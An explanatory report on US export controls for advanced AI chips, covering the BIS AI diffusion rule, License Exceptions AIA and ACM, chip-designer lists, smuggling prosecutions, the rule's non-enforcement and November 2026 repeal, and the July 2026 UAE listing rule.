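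If the presumption is not overcome, the foundry can still ship the chip, but it must treat it as 3A090.a and have a license or an exception wherever such chips need one. Because BIS never enforced the worldwide license requirement, the presumption has mattered mainly for shipments to restricted destinations and to companies from Macau and the D:5 countries.

### Approved and authorized companies

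An approved designer is one that BIS names in Supplement No. 6 to Part 740. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, and the AI chip maker Cerebras. Most were American, but the list also included MediaTek and Realtek from Taiwan, Sony and Mitsubishi from Japan, and Infineon, NXP and Nokia from Europe.

Other designers can apply. They must describe their ownership, any ties to governments or armed forces, and the chips they expect to make, and they must accept on-site reviews by US officials. A committee of US agencies decides, considering the company's compliance record and its home country's export controls, among other factors. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country cannot join.

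An authorized designer, despite the name, needed no decision from BIS under the original terms. It had to

- have its headquarters in Taiwan or a country in Group A:1 (mostly members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement) or A:5,
- be located outside Macau and the D:5 countries, with no ultimate parent headquartered there, and
- agree to give the foundry information that the foundry would pass on to BIS.

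These countries include all 18 allies on the AIA list, as well as Poland and India. So an Indian designer's chips could qualify for AIA when sold to a German buyer, even though Indian buyers could not use AIA themselves. Israel and Singapore are in neither A:1 nor A:5, so designers based there had to seek approval from the start.

BIS named 24 approved packaging companies in Supplement No. 7. They include packaging specialists such as Amkor and ASE, and chipmakers that do their own packaging, such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel. The list also includes GlobalFoundries, so BIS trusted it to count transistors even though its government ownership probably disqualified it from receiving chips under ACM.

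The contents page of Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 740* shows that both lists were still in the regulations in August 2026. The designer list may have grown considerably. In April 2026 BIS forecast that giving companies more time to apply would add 20 approved designers to the original 33. It gave no comparable figure for packaging companies.

### What changed in AIA and ACM

BIS inserted the same condition into both exceptions, but only for some of the items they covered.

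| Items | As published on 15 January | As amended on 16 January |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips (3A090.a) | Eligible under both | Eligible only "if designed by an approved or authorized integrated circuit designer" |
| Some encryption products that meet the chip thresholds (parts of 5A002.z and 5A992.z) | Eligible under both | Same condition |
| Boards and servers containing advanced chips (4A090.a and others) | Eligible under both | No change |
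| Weaker chips (3A090.b) | Eligible under ACM only | No change |
| Technology for making chips (3E001) | Eligible under ACM only | No change |

The amendment would have made little difference to most AIA buyers, because they buy boards and servers. It would have affected ACM more, because foundries and packaging plants send each other bare chips. A designer with neither status could still have used ACM to send its design to a foundry in Taiwan, but the foundry could not have used ACM to send the resulting chips to a packaging plant in Malaysia.

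A board containing the same chips would have qualified for either exception. BIS was mostly concerned with foundries shipping to designers and packaging companies, and it may have assumed that a suspect chip would never reach a board.

The drafting was again careless. ACM lists one group of encryption products, 5A002.z.2, both with and without the condition. As first published, the last paragraph of the note on the presumption applied the presumption to chips below the transistor limits, but BIS's introduction describes the reverse. The January text also attached the worldwide license requirement to everything in 3A090 "except 3A090.a", which covers the chips BIS wanted to control. BIS corrected the entry in February.

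### A listed US designer

Suppose Nvidia, an approved designer, orders a data-center processor with a TPP of 36,000 and a network chip with 40 billion transistors and almost no TPP from TSMC.

TSMC has to presume that the network chip is an advanced AI chip. Nvidia's data sheet overcomes the presumption regardless of the chip's transistor count, so TSMC can ship the chip without a license for advanced AI chips.

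The processor's data sheet shows that it falls under 3A090.a. If BIS had enforced the diffusion rule, TSMC would have needed authorization to send it to a packaging plant in Malaysia. ACM would have been available because Nvidia was approved. A German board maker with no foreign parent could have bought the packaged chips under AIA.

### An unlisted start-up in the Netherlands

A start-up in Eindhoven, owned by its founders, might design a camera chip with 12 billion transistors and a low TPP, and an AI chip with 45 billion transistors and a TPP of 6,000. The start-up is not on the approved list, but the Netherlands is in A:5, so it can become an authorized designer by agreeing to supply the required information.

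TSMC then has to complete a vetting form with 21 questions, including whether the start-up lacks a website, whether its order is too large for a company of its size, and whether its managers overlap with those of a company on a US screening list. Any "yes" that TSMC cannot explain is a red flag. Every quarter, TSMC also has to report to BIS which advanced chips it sold to the start-up, and how many. It does not have to file these reports for Nvidia.

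In return, the start-up can clear its camera chip with a data sheet, and its AI chip would have been eligible for AIA and ACM on the same terms as Nvidia's. This seems fair for a small company, since the foundry does most of the paperwork. BIS expected 1,704 more submissions connected with the two exceptions, taking a total of 385 hours, or less than 14 minutes each. That estimate looks too low if many of the submissions involve the vetting form.

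If the start-up had refused to share the information, TSMC could have cleared the camera chip by packaging it and attesting to the transistor count. But the AI chip would have been ineligible for both exceptions. Under the worldwide requirement, TSMC would have needed a license even to deliver it to Eindhoven, although BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of approval.

If a Chinese company bought the start-up, the start-up could not be an approved or authorized designer. Under the 2025 text, TSMC could still have cleared the camera chip by its transistor count, because the two packaging routes did not depend on who designed it.

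### Later deadlines and the November 2026 changes

The chip-designer rule remains in force. BIS's May 2025 decision not to enforce the diffusion rule did not cover it, and BIS has amended the chip-designer rule twice in 2026.

Authorized status was meant to be temporary. After 13 April 2026, designers would keep it only if they had applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. The first amendment, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), issued that April, moved the date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications.

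If the Dutch start-up applies on 31 December 2026, it can remain authorized until late June 2027 while it waits, because the 180 days run from the date of the application. On a literal reading, a company that applied earlier, in May 2026, and is still waiting would lose its status at the start of 2027. BIS's summary suggests that the agency meant to give applicants 180 days after the deadline.

The second amendment, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where advanced chips need a license. The same rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to those places. According to Morrison Foerster, the reduction affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and the routes they lose depend on their location or their ultimate parent's headquarters.

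The South Korean journalist 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the United States had sharply cut back the route through approved packaging companies to stop Chinese firms from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries. The article described effects on Samsung's foundry business and on Korean packaging companies, which had used the route to process orders quickly. A genuine Singapore start-up with a small camera chip now faces the same obstacle as a shell company. Since it cannot become authorized, its most reliable way around the presumption is to apply for approval.

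## Would the conditions have stopped diversion, and at what cost?

The conditions probably would not have stopped diversion in most of the smuggling cases that prosecutors brought in 2025 and 2026. Most of the routes described in those cases ran through Southeast Asia, where AIA did not apply to chips, and the defendants had allegedly lied about where the chips were going. The conditions would have worked better on established companies that wanted to stay within the law. They would have required little paperwork from allied buyers. The larger burdens would have fallen on sellers that misjudged a buyer's ownership and on companies just outside the allied group.

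### What the conditions offered

A buyer that signed the AIA certification and then resold its chips to China would have broken a written promise as well as the law. US law already allowed up to 20 years in prison for a willful export violation, and civil penalties of up to twice the value of the deal. The signature would have made a case easier to prove, because the buyer could hardly have claimed not to know the rules. The buyer's promise about renting out computing power also created a new duty.

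BIS can cut a company off from US chips by putting it on the Entity List. This threat works best on companies that depend on further supplies, such as large cloud companies. A trading company set up for a few shipments has less reason to care.

AIA relied on the buyer's word because neither BIS nor the exporter had to visit the data center. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members make up more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, questioned whether BIS had the resources to enforce the diffusion rule. BIS can inspect controlled goods abroad even if an exception doesn't provide for it, but inspections can fail too, and people willing to deceive inspectors would also have signed a false form. In August 2025, the compliance team of Super Micro Computer, a US server maker, recorded a count of 2,107 servers, but prosecutors allege that the real equipment had already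 gone to China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

BIS would have received certifications only for the largest allied buyers. The threshold of 16,000 H100s made sense for BIS's main concern, since a cluster that could train the most advanced models is roughly that size. But a Chinese company can also build up a cluster from many smaller purchases, so the threshold did little to prevent diversion, BIS's other aim.

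The headquarters test added little to existing controls on Chinese subsidiaries in allied countries, because sales to them already required licenses, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in its May guidance. AIA did newly exclude subsidiaries of companies headquartered in middle-tier countries. Ownership tests also do little to stop a Chinese buyer that hides behind an apparently local company.

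The promise about rentals left Chinese companies free to rent chips for smaller training runs, and the provider would have relied partly on what the customer told it, though a training run big enough to break the promise would have been hard to miss. The US government has since decided that smaller rentals matter too. In November 2026, BIS released a rule, written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centers in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a license for chips going to a data center that provides companies from Macau or the D:5 countries with more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, which would need about ten years to complete a training run covered by the AIA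 promise.

### Smuggling cases from 2025 and 2026

Prosecutions are an imperfect test because they reveal only the schemes that somebody noticed, and US prosecutors are most likely to hear about goods that started in the United States. Diversion from a data center in Europe might go unnoticed for longer. Many of the charges are also still unproven.

In November 2025, US authorities arrested four men accused of sending Nvidia chips from Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025) describes hundreds of chips worth millions of dollars. AIA did not cover chips for either transit country. LPP, the exception for small orders, could have covered a few hundred chips, but only if the real buyer was eligible. LPP required exporters to send BIS the buyer's certification within 30 days of the shipment,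 so BIS might have had a name to check after the chips had left. But the accused were allegedly the exporters, so they would have handled that paperwork themselves.

A much larger case followed in October 2026, when US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China through third countries, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). At CSIS's price of $25,000 per H100, $300 million buys about 12,000 chips. If one allied buyer had ordered that many under AIA, its certification would have stayed in the exporter's files. An order of the same value for newer chips might have crossed the threshold.

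In a Los Angeles case, the declared destinations were Malaysia and Singapore, and prosecutors said that neither required a license at the time, EconoTimes reports. Under the worldwide license requirement, an exporter shipping more than a small order there would have had to name a buyer and produce a purchase order first. BIS might still have approved the sale, because it presumed approval until the country cap was used up. But it would have had a chance to review the deal, which it would not have had under License Exceptions AIA or ACM.

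The Super Micro case is the largest, and its route included an ally. US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers assembled in the United States to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Engadget's *Three people have been charged with illegally exporting NVIDIA GPUs to China* reports that the purchases totaled $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025, and that the servers were ordered in the names of Southeast Asian companies and passed through Taiwan. One defendant, a broker, signed a plea agreement in November 2026 covering four counts, EconoTimes reports. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and the third man, who lives in Taiwan, remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged the company.

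Stopping in Taiwan would not have made the shipments eligible for AIA, because the EAR treats a shipment that only passes through a country as an export to its final destination, and the declared buyers were outside Tier 1. ACM might have covered servers that a seller was storing in a Taiwanese warehouse before finding a buyer. The seller would then have had to record how many arrived and how many left. Those records would have shown that the servers had left, but not necessarily where they ended up.

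Taiwan was more central to a case its own prosecutors brought in August 2026. They charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, over exports of AI servers to mainland China, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a scheme involving 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers. Prosecutors allege that 74 of them entered China, EconoTimes reports.

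This case comes closest to testing AIA. If the first owner of the servers was a Taiwanese company with no foreign parent, AIA would have covered the sale, and the owner would have promised not to pass the servers to anyone outside Tier 1. BIS would probably not have seen that promise, because all 130 servers together come to about a quarter of the reporting threshold for a single buyer (about 62 million TPP, assuming eight chips per server and 60,000 TPP per chip).

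The Taiwanese charges lend some support to BIS's decision to choose allies partly for their measures against diversion, since Taiwan acted without any AIA paperwork. They also suggest that BIS was right to see some risk in allied countries.

As reported, none of these cases involves chips taken from a foundry or packaging plant. That is mildly encouraging for ACM, although its counts, made every six months, would have been slow to reveal a theft. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept ACM when it repealed most of the diffusion rule. In the repealing rule, BIS also added license requirements for five countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing diversion risks. Some of the five are on the smuggling routes, and none is among the 18 allies.

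### BIS's estimate of the paperwork

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the whole diffusion rule to produce 800 extra submissions. It assumed an average of 1.5 hours for an exception filing and just under 30 minutes for a license application. If all 800 had been exception filings, they would have taken 1,200 hours, or about 30 weeks of work for one person, which is very little for an industry that sells thousands of chips at $25,000 each.

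But the estimate covers submissions to the government, and most AIA paperwork would have passed between sellers and buyers. Suppose a server maker has 200 allied customers and sends each one ten shipments a year. In the first year it needs 200 certifications and 2,000 shipment notices. The work takes 400 hours, using BIS's figures of 1.5 hours per certification and, for each notice, the three minutes it allows for an electronic export filing. Three companies of this size would reach the full 1,200 hours without submitting anything to BIS.

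The figure of 800 also looks low for the exceptions that did require submissions. BIS said that exceptions rarely require submissions, which was true of AIA for most buyers but not of LPP.

For an individual allied buyer, the burden was still light. In the example, 400 hours comes to 12 minutes per shipment, and the buyer's share is mostly one signed form. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, Morrison Foerster concluded there were "effectively no export restrictions" to Tier 1 destinations. CSIS called these countries' access near-frictionless. Both descriptions are fair for a company whose owners and customers are all in Tier 1, but less accurate for a cloud company with customers in Brazil or India.

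The 12-minute figure also excludes the work of tracing each buyer's ultimate parent, which is quick for a listed carmaker but slow for a private company with several layers of holding companies. Since AIA made no allowance for honest mistakes, a cautious seller might have turned such a private company away or applied for a license it did not need. BIS did not estimate the cost of either.

### What industry said about AIA and ACM

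Much of the public criticism from chip and cloud companies targeted the whole rule or the country caps. Nvidia objected in January 2025 to government control over how US companies design and market their products worldwide. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained the next month about the limits on building data centers in middle-tier countries.

The Semiconductor Industry Association went into more detail in its April 2025 filing with BIS. It made seven specific comments, which it described as non-exhaustive, including one about ACM and one about the choice of Tier 1 countries. It did not use any of them to challenge AIA's certification, its reporting threshold or its limits on renting out chips.

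The association objected that ACM left out maintenance, repair and refurbishment. The older RPL exception would have covered some shipments for such work, but the rest would have needed licenses. BIS could have avoided this by adding a few words to ACM, and it is hard to see what security the agency gained by leaving them out.

The association also objected to keeping ACM records for transfers between companies in the same group, which other exceptions, such as the one for encryption products, do not require. This complaint is weaker, because thieves can take chips from a subsidiary's plant as easily as from a contractor's, and a group that already tracks its stock could have used the same records.

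The association's request for a definition of "headquartered", and for a clear procedure for confirming where a company's controlling headquarters is, deserved more attention from BIS. BIS had used the term since 2023 without defining it. Companies could ask for an advisory opinion, but that takes time. Under the earlier rules the question mattered mainly for companies with links to China, but License Exception AIA made it matter for every allied sale.

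Other objections were about how BIS had made the rule. In a letter to the president published by the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC, 2025), trade associations complained that BIS had issued the rule without first asking for public comments or consulting industry and academia. BIS was legally free to skip those steps. It did accept comments for four months before companies had to comply, which might have been enough time to fix gaps such as the one for repairs.

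BIS then announced that it would not enforce the rule, which created further uncertainty about whether companies could still use the new exceptions. In June 2025, a Semiconductor Industry Association official said some companies had heard that they could, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). He found this confusing because BIS planned to rescind the rule.

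### Allies left outside Tier 1

Only ten of the 27 EU members were in Tier 1. On the day BIS released the rule, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič expressed concern about the limits on the other 17 and argued that selling chips to the whole EU without limits was in the United States' own interest.

The AIA promises would have conflicted with the EU's single market, where goods can generally cross internal borders without a license. A German company could have moved its servers freely from Munich to its own subsidiary in Rotterdam, but would have needed BIS's authorization to move them to a subsidiary in Warsaw.

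CSIS predicted that Poland and the Baltic states would feel bitterly slighted. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the exclusion of Poland and Czechia inexplicable and counted more than 20 NATO allies outside Tier 1. The correct number is 19 of NATO's 32 members.

Companies in these countries could still use LPP and apply for licenses up to the cap, which answers the complaint about supply, at least for countries with modest plans. It does not explain why BIS trusted Poland less than it trusted Spain, and none of the smuggling cases above is reported to have used Poland, Czechia or a Baltic state as a transit point.

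The association wanted BIS to use its existing Country Groups instead of the tiers, and described A:5 and A:6 as low-risk. This would have added Poland and Czechia to the list and saved exporters from learning a new set of categories. It would also have added Singapore, which is in A:6. Singapore is one of the declared destinations in the Los Angeles case, and BIS has since imposed a license requirement on it because of diversion. A separate list was therefore reasonable, even if BIS's choices for it were hard to follow.

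### Objections to the country caps

AIA and ACM shipments did not count toward the country caps, so the following objections are not arguments against either exception.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| One large cloud company could use up a country's whole cap, and suppliers would rush to apply first (Semiconductor Industry Association). | Trusted data-center operators could seek allowances outside the cap. Each license application also needed a firm order. |
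| India and Luxembourg had the same cap (Semiconductor Industry Association). | BIS could double a country's cap, but this would not have made up for such a difference in size. |
| Replacements for failed chips could use up the cap (Semiconductor Industry Association). | BIS said failed chips would stop counting. It did not explain how it would learn of the failures. |
| Chips would count again in each country that helped to make them, so that 0.9 million TPP became 2.7 million (Semiconductor Industry Association). | This could happen only to shipments that needed a license because ACM did not cover them. |
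| The cap of 50,000 H100s would shrink to about 13,000 GB300s (CSIS). | The smaller number of chips has the same total TPP. The demand for computing power was growing, however. |
| Middle-tier countries might develop or buy alternatives to US technology (CSIS). | CSIS itself did not expect Huawei and other Chinese companies to replace Nvidia in the short term. |

Defenders could also say that the caps would have affected few countries, because the United States and its Tier 1 allies had more than 75% of the world's AI data-center capacity. CSIS replied that this understated the harm to countries with large plans, such as Malaysia, which was on course to have the world's third-largest data-center industry by 2026.

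The smuggling cases support the security argument for the caps more strongly than the one for AIA or ACM. At $25,000 per H100, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy 100,000 chips, twice a middle-tier country's three-year cap. The real number was probably lower, since a server's price covers more than its chips. Even at half that number, one buyer's orders would have filled a country's cap, and BIS would then have reviewed applications for more chips under a presumption of denial.

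## Do the exceptions still have legal force, and how are trusted shipments cleared now?

ACM is still in force, but AIA probably is not. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS repealed most of the diffusion rule but kept ACM in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Without a worldwide license requirement, AIA would serve little purpose. For the 18 months before the repeal, both exceptions stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) while BIS declined to enforce the rule that had created them. Most shipments to allied buyers now need no license, as before 2025. For the United Arab Emirates (UAE), BIS adopted a different method in July 2026, naming the recipients it trusts.

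### From the effective date to the repeal

The diffusion rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had to comply with most of it from 15 May. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. It planned to publish a regulation rescinding the rule and to issue a replacement later.

Commerce issued two versions of the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the audit office of the US Congress, notes that Commerce "announced" a rescission on its website but "initiated" one in a PDF. The PDF was more accurate, because an agency has to issue a new regulation to repeal an existing one. Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun that process and that the rule would stay in the CFR until the process was finished.

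BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had said in a 2025 regulatory agenda that it planned to rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule's changes, so it may have meant to keep parts such as ACM from the start.

License Exception AIA was still in the eCFR on 7 August 2026. Lexaris listed both exceptions alongside a supplement that BIS had added in July. The formal repeal that Gayed reported came in November, a year and a half after the announcement.

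### Could a press release suspend the rule?

Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject the rule. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the Commerce announcement was itself a rule that Congress should have received.

GAO decided on 12 May 2026 that the planned rescission of the diffusion rule was not yet ready for review, but that Commerce's decision not to enforce it was itself a rule. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO replied that Commerce had not sought comments or issued a draft, and was acting as if it had already repealed the diffusion rule.

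Agencies often choose which violations to pursue, and GAO had accepted some of these choices as internal matters. For example, the Department of Education once gave student borrowers 12 months without the usual penalties for missed payments. GAO did not require the department to notify Congress, because the payments remained due and interest kept accruing. Commerce's announcement, by contrast, in practice suspended the diffusion rule's obligations for every company. Commerce had told GAO that the decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to argue that the matter was internal.

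GAO seems right about the substance, since companies could hardly have treated the announcement as an internal staffing decision. But its opinions do not bind the courts or Commerce, and BIS continued as before. Commerce had not sent the announcement to Congress when the law firm Pillsbury wrote about GAO's decision.

GAO wrote in its decision that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect, so a server maker shipping to a German carmaker in June 2026 still formally needed the AIA license exception. But the agency responsible for enforcing that requirement had said it would not do so.

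### The risk from past shipments

Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their shipments against the diffusion rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. It also cited General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which bars companies from dealing in goods they know were exported unlawfully. That prohibition could affect companies other than the exporter, such as one that later resold or serviced the German carmaker's servers.

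The risk seems small for an ordinary allied sale, because the exporter would argue that it relied on a public statement by BIS, and a penalty for doing so would be hard to defend. The November repeal may not remove the risk, because repealing a rule does not by itself excuse earlier violations. Unless BIS has excused them, exporters could face a case over the last of these shipments until November 2031.

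An exporter could have avoided this risk by using AIA anyway. But the buyer would have had to sign the certification and accept its limits, while its competitors bought the same chips without doing either. Few buyers would have agreed to that just to protect their supplier from an unlikely prosecution.

### What BIS enforced

BIS set out the scope of its enforcement in July 2026, in a rule on the UAE that the Federal Register published as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. Apart from special treatment for the UAE, it was enforcing the license requirement for advanced chips only when they were going to

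- a country in Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6, or
- a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company was located.

These are essentially the limits that applied from November 2023 until the diffusion rule. The table compares them with the text of the EAR in August 2026, for data-center chips that meet the condition on designers.

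| Shipment | Text of the EAR | What BIS enforced |
|---|---|---|
| To a German carmaker with no foreign parent | License required, AIA available | No license required |
| To a Polish company in Poland | License required, LPP available for small orders | No license required |
| To a Chinese-owned company in Germany | License required | License required |
| To a private packaging plant in Malaysia | License required, ACM available | No license required |
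| To a private server assembler in Vietnam | License required, ACM available | License required, with no statement on whether ACM could be used |

The Malaysian plant's position changed on 19 November 2026, when BIS's new license requirement for Malaysia took effect.

### The guidance of 31 May 2026

The second part of BIS's enforcement policy had been in doubt for a year because of how BIS drafted the diffusion rule. The 2023 controls on companies from Macau and the D:5 countries covered both advanced and weaker chips. In the diffusion rule, BIS moved the requirement for advanced chips into the new worldwide license requirement and left the requirement for weaker chips where it was. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it appeared to have also dropped its control on these companies for advanced chips. A Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia would still have needed a license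 for weaker chips, but apparently not for H100s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the license requirement for these companies still applied everywhere outside the United States. It reasoned that it had stopped enforcing only what the diffusion rule had added, and this requirement predated the rule. On 17 June, BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covered computers and other products containing the chips.

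Until further notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed genuine data center operators that otherwise complied with the EAR to continue using, storing, servicing and disposing of chips they already had. It also referred exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which suggests it thought some had misread its policy.

The guidance leaves open what happens to an exporter that makes an honest mistake about who owns its buyer. The 2023 version of the requirement depended on the exporter's "knowledge" of that ownership. In the guidance, BIS places the requirement in section 742.6, with the worldwide license requirement, and does not mention knowledge. The law firm Covington instead describes BIS as extending the older control, which still covers weaker chips, to advanced chips. An exporter that properly checked its buyer probably still has a defense if Covington is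 right, but may not if the requirement rests only on section 742.6.

### A shipment to Germany

Suppose a Texas server maker sells 1,000 AI servers to a German carmaker with no foreign parent. The seller must classify the servers, check who owns the carmaker, and check that no prohibited user or use is involved. No license is then required to ship them, whatever the size of the order, and the seller needs no certification from the carmaker.

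AIA would have excluded German subsidiaries of companies from outside Tier 1, so they benefited even more when BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule. They can buy chips on the same terms as the carmaker.

If the buyer is a cloud company, the server maker also needs to ask about the buyer's customers. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of enforcement, BIS warned that exporters may need a license if they know the chips will train AI models for companies from Macau or the D:5 countries. According to Covington, this applies when the exporter also knows the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covers US persons who support such training, even if they export nothing.

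The warning is narrower than the AIA promise on rentals because it does not affect a Brazilian customer training a very large closed model. But it is also broader because it has no minimum model size, so even a small training run for a Chinese military intelligence agency could require a license. The November 2026 rule on remote access, with its limit of 12 million TPP, now applies as well.

The rules on resale have changed twice. Promises made under License Exception AIA restricted sales such as one of used servers from Amsterdam to São Paulo. From May 2025, that sale needed no license because BIS was not enforcing the requirement for Brazil. Since 19 November 2026, it has needed authorization again.

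### Could an exporter use ACM for Vietnam?

An exporter sending advanced chips to Vietnam needed authorization throughout this period, so it mattered whether BIS would honor ACM. The earlier temporary general license covered much of the same work until the end of 2025. BIS did not end that license in the diffusion rule. Its list of the EAR parts it was amending did not include part 736, which contained the license. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a law-firm summary, described ACM as building on the temporary license.

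The two permissions therefore overlapped for most of 2025. By 22 May 2026 the temporary license was no longer in the regulations, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736* showed only "Reserved" in its place. A company sending chips to a Vietnamese assembler after the end of 2025 could use ACM, if BIS accepted it, or apply for a license.

The text of the EAR supported using ACM. In July 2026, eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* still listed ACM among the few exceptions available for advanced chips going to D:1 countries. BIS's May guidance had also referred exporters to that list. A promise not to enforce a rule's burdens does not obviously withdraw the permissions in the same rule.

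There were also reasons for caution. Covington wrote that BIS was enforcing the destination requirement only as it had applied before 13 January 2025, when ACM did not exist. GAO thought the announcement had suspended the rule's license exception provisions as well as its requirements. The reference in the May guidance is weaker support than it looks, because it concerned companies from Macau and the D:5 countries, which could not use ACM anyway.

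BIS did not answer the question in the May guidance or the July rule, and neither Covington nor Pillsbury took it up. The argument for relying on ACM was stronger, since BIS had left the exception in the regulations when it could have suspended it at any time. Still, a cautious exporter would have asked BIS first or applied for a license. BIS had generally presumed approval for Vietnam, so the main drawback would have been delay.

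BIS kept ACM in November, which largely settles whether the exception still has legal force for future shipments. More shipments also need authorization now. For a chip packaged in Malaysia, built into a server in Vietnam and stored in Singapore, BIS was enforcing a license requirement in the summer of 2026 only for the shipment to Vietnam. Now the shipments to Malaysia and Singapore need authorization too, and ACM can cover all three if its terms are unchanged. Without ACM, BIS's new controls on diversion would have required individual licenses for much of the industry's routine packaging work, which is probably why BIS kept it.

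Foreign-owned plants in China, which ACM has never covered, have no such replacement for the temporary license.

### Did anyone use the exceptions?

There is little evidence on whether anyone shipped chips under the two exceptions. Exporters could enter the codes for both in the US filing system from late January 2025, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C73*. A Semiconductor Industry Association official said in June 2025 that some companies had heard they could use the new exceptions, but neither fact shows that any did.

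AIA probably had very few users. Allied buyers did not need it before 15 May 2025, and by then BIS had said it would not enforce the requirement. The most likely users were exporters that wanted to remove the legal risk or had already prepared the paperwork.

ACM had more potential users because it covered design work that the temporary license did not. After that license expired, ACM was also the only broad permission for assembly in Vietnam. But US filing data would not show all use of ACM, since it leaves out shipments between foreign countries.

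### The July 2026 rule for the United Arab Emirates

Effective 10 July 2026, BIS removed the UAE from Groups D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5, the most favored of the groups that matter for chips. Under BIS's enforcement policy, that would normally have ended the UAE's license requirement for advanced chips. BIS instead kept the requirement but waived it for recipients named in a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740.

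In the Federal Register, BIS explained its more favorable treatment of the UAE by citing military cooperation, the UAE's export controls, a technology agreement from May 2025 and more than $1 trillion of UAE investment in the United States. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. It did not list investment in the United States among its reasons for choosing the AIA countries.

Some recipients can also use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) for other controlled goods, such as thermal cameras for data-center security.

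| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a license | STA | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned corporations, and agencies' contractors and grantees |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
| G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and Core42, its cloud business | Yes | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 |
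| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No | No | BIS intends to review license applications favorably |
| Other companies | No | No | May apply to join the list |

The owner of the chips and every end user must be on the list. Microsoft can therefore receive chips for its own data center in Abu Dhabi, but cannot use its status to buy them for an unlisted local company. BIS did not explain whether a customer renting the chips remotely counts as an end user. Such a customer probably does not, because otherwise a listed cloud company could serve only other listed organizations.

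The Part 744 controls on particular users and uses still apply to companies on the list. For example, an exporter needs a license if it knows that chips going to a listed company will be used to train a model for Chinese military intelligence.

Covington points out that BIS added the waiver to the license requirement for weaker chips but did not change the worldwide requirement, which covered advanced chips. Exporters of advanced chips had to rely on the wording of Supplement No. 8 and BIS's explanation. The UAE requirement for advanced chips also depended on a provision that BIS was not enforcing for most other countries, so deleting that provision would have freed chip sales to the whole UAE.

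The UAE's move out of Country Group D:4 may also have opened a route for unlisted companies. The restriction that seemed to block LPP for Vietnam also covered D:4 countries, so it stopped applying to the UAE after the move. Read literally, the regulations then allowed an unlisted Emirati company to receive about 1,700 H100s a year without approval. BIS did not mention LPP in the July rule and probably did not intend this. If LPP ended with most of the diffusion rule in November, the route has closed.

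### Joining the list and staying on it

A company that wants to join sends BIS a request for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS has five more days to tell the company, and if the answer is yes, it begins adding the company to the list in the regulations. BIS set no deadline for completing the listing, although exporters can't ship without a license until the company is listed. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* still contained the procedure in late August 2026.

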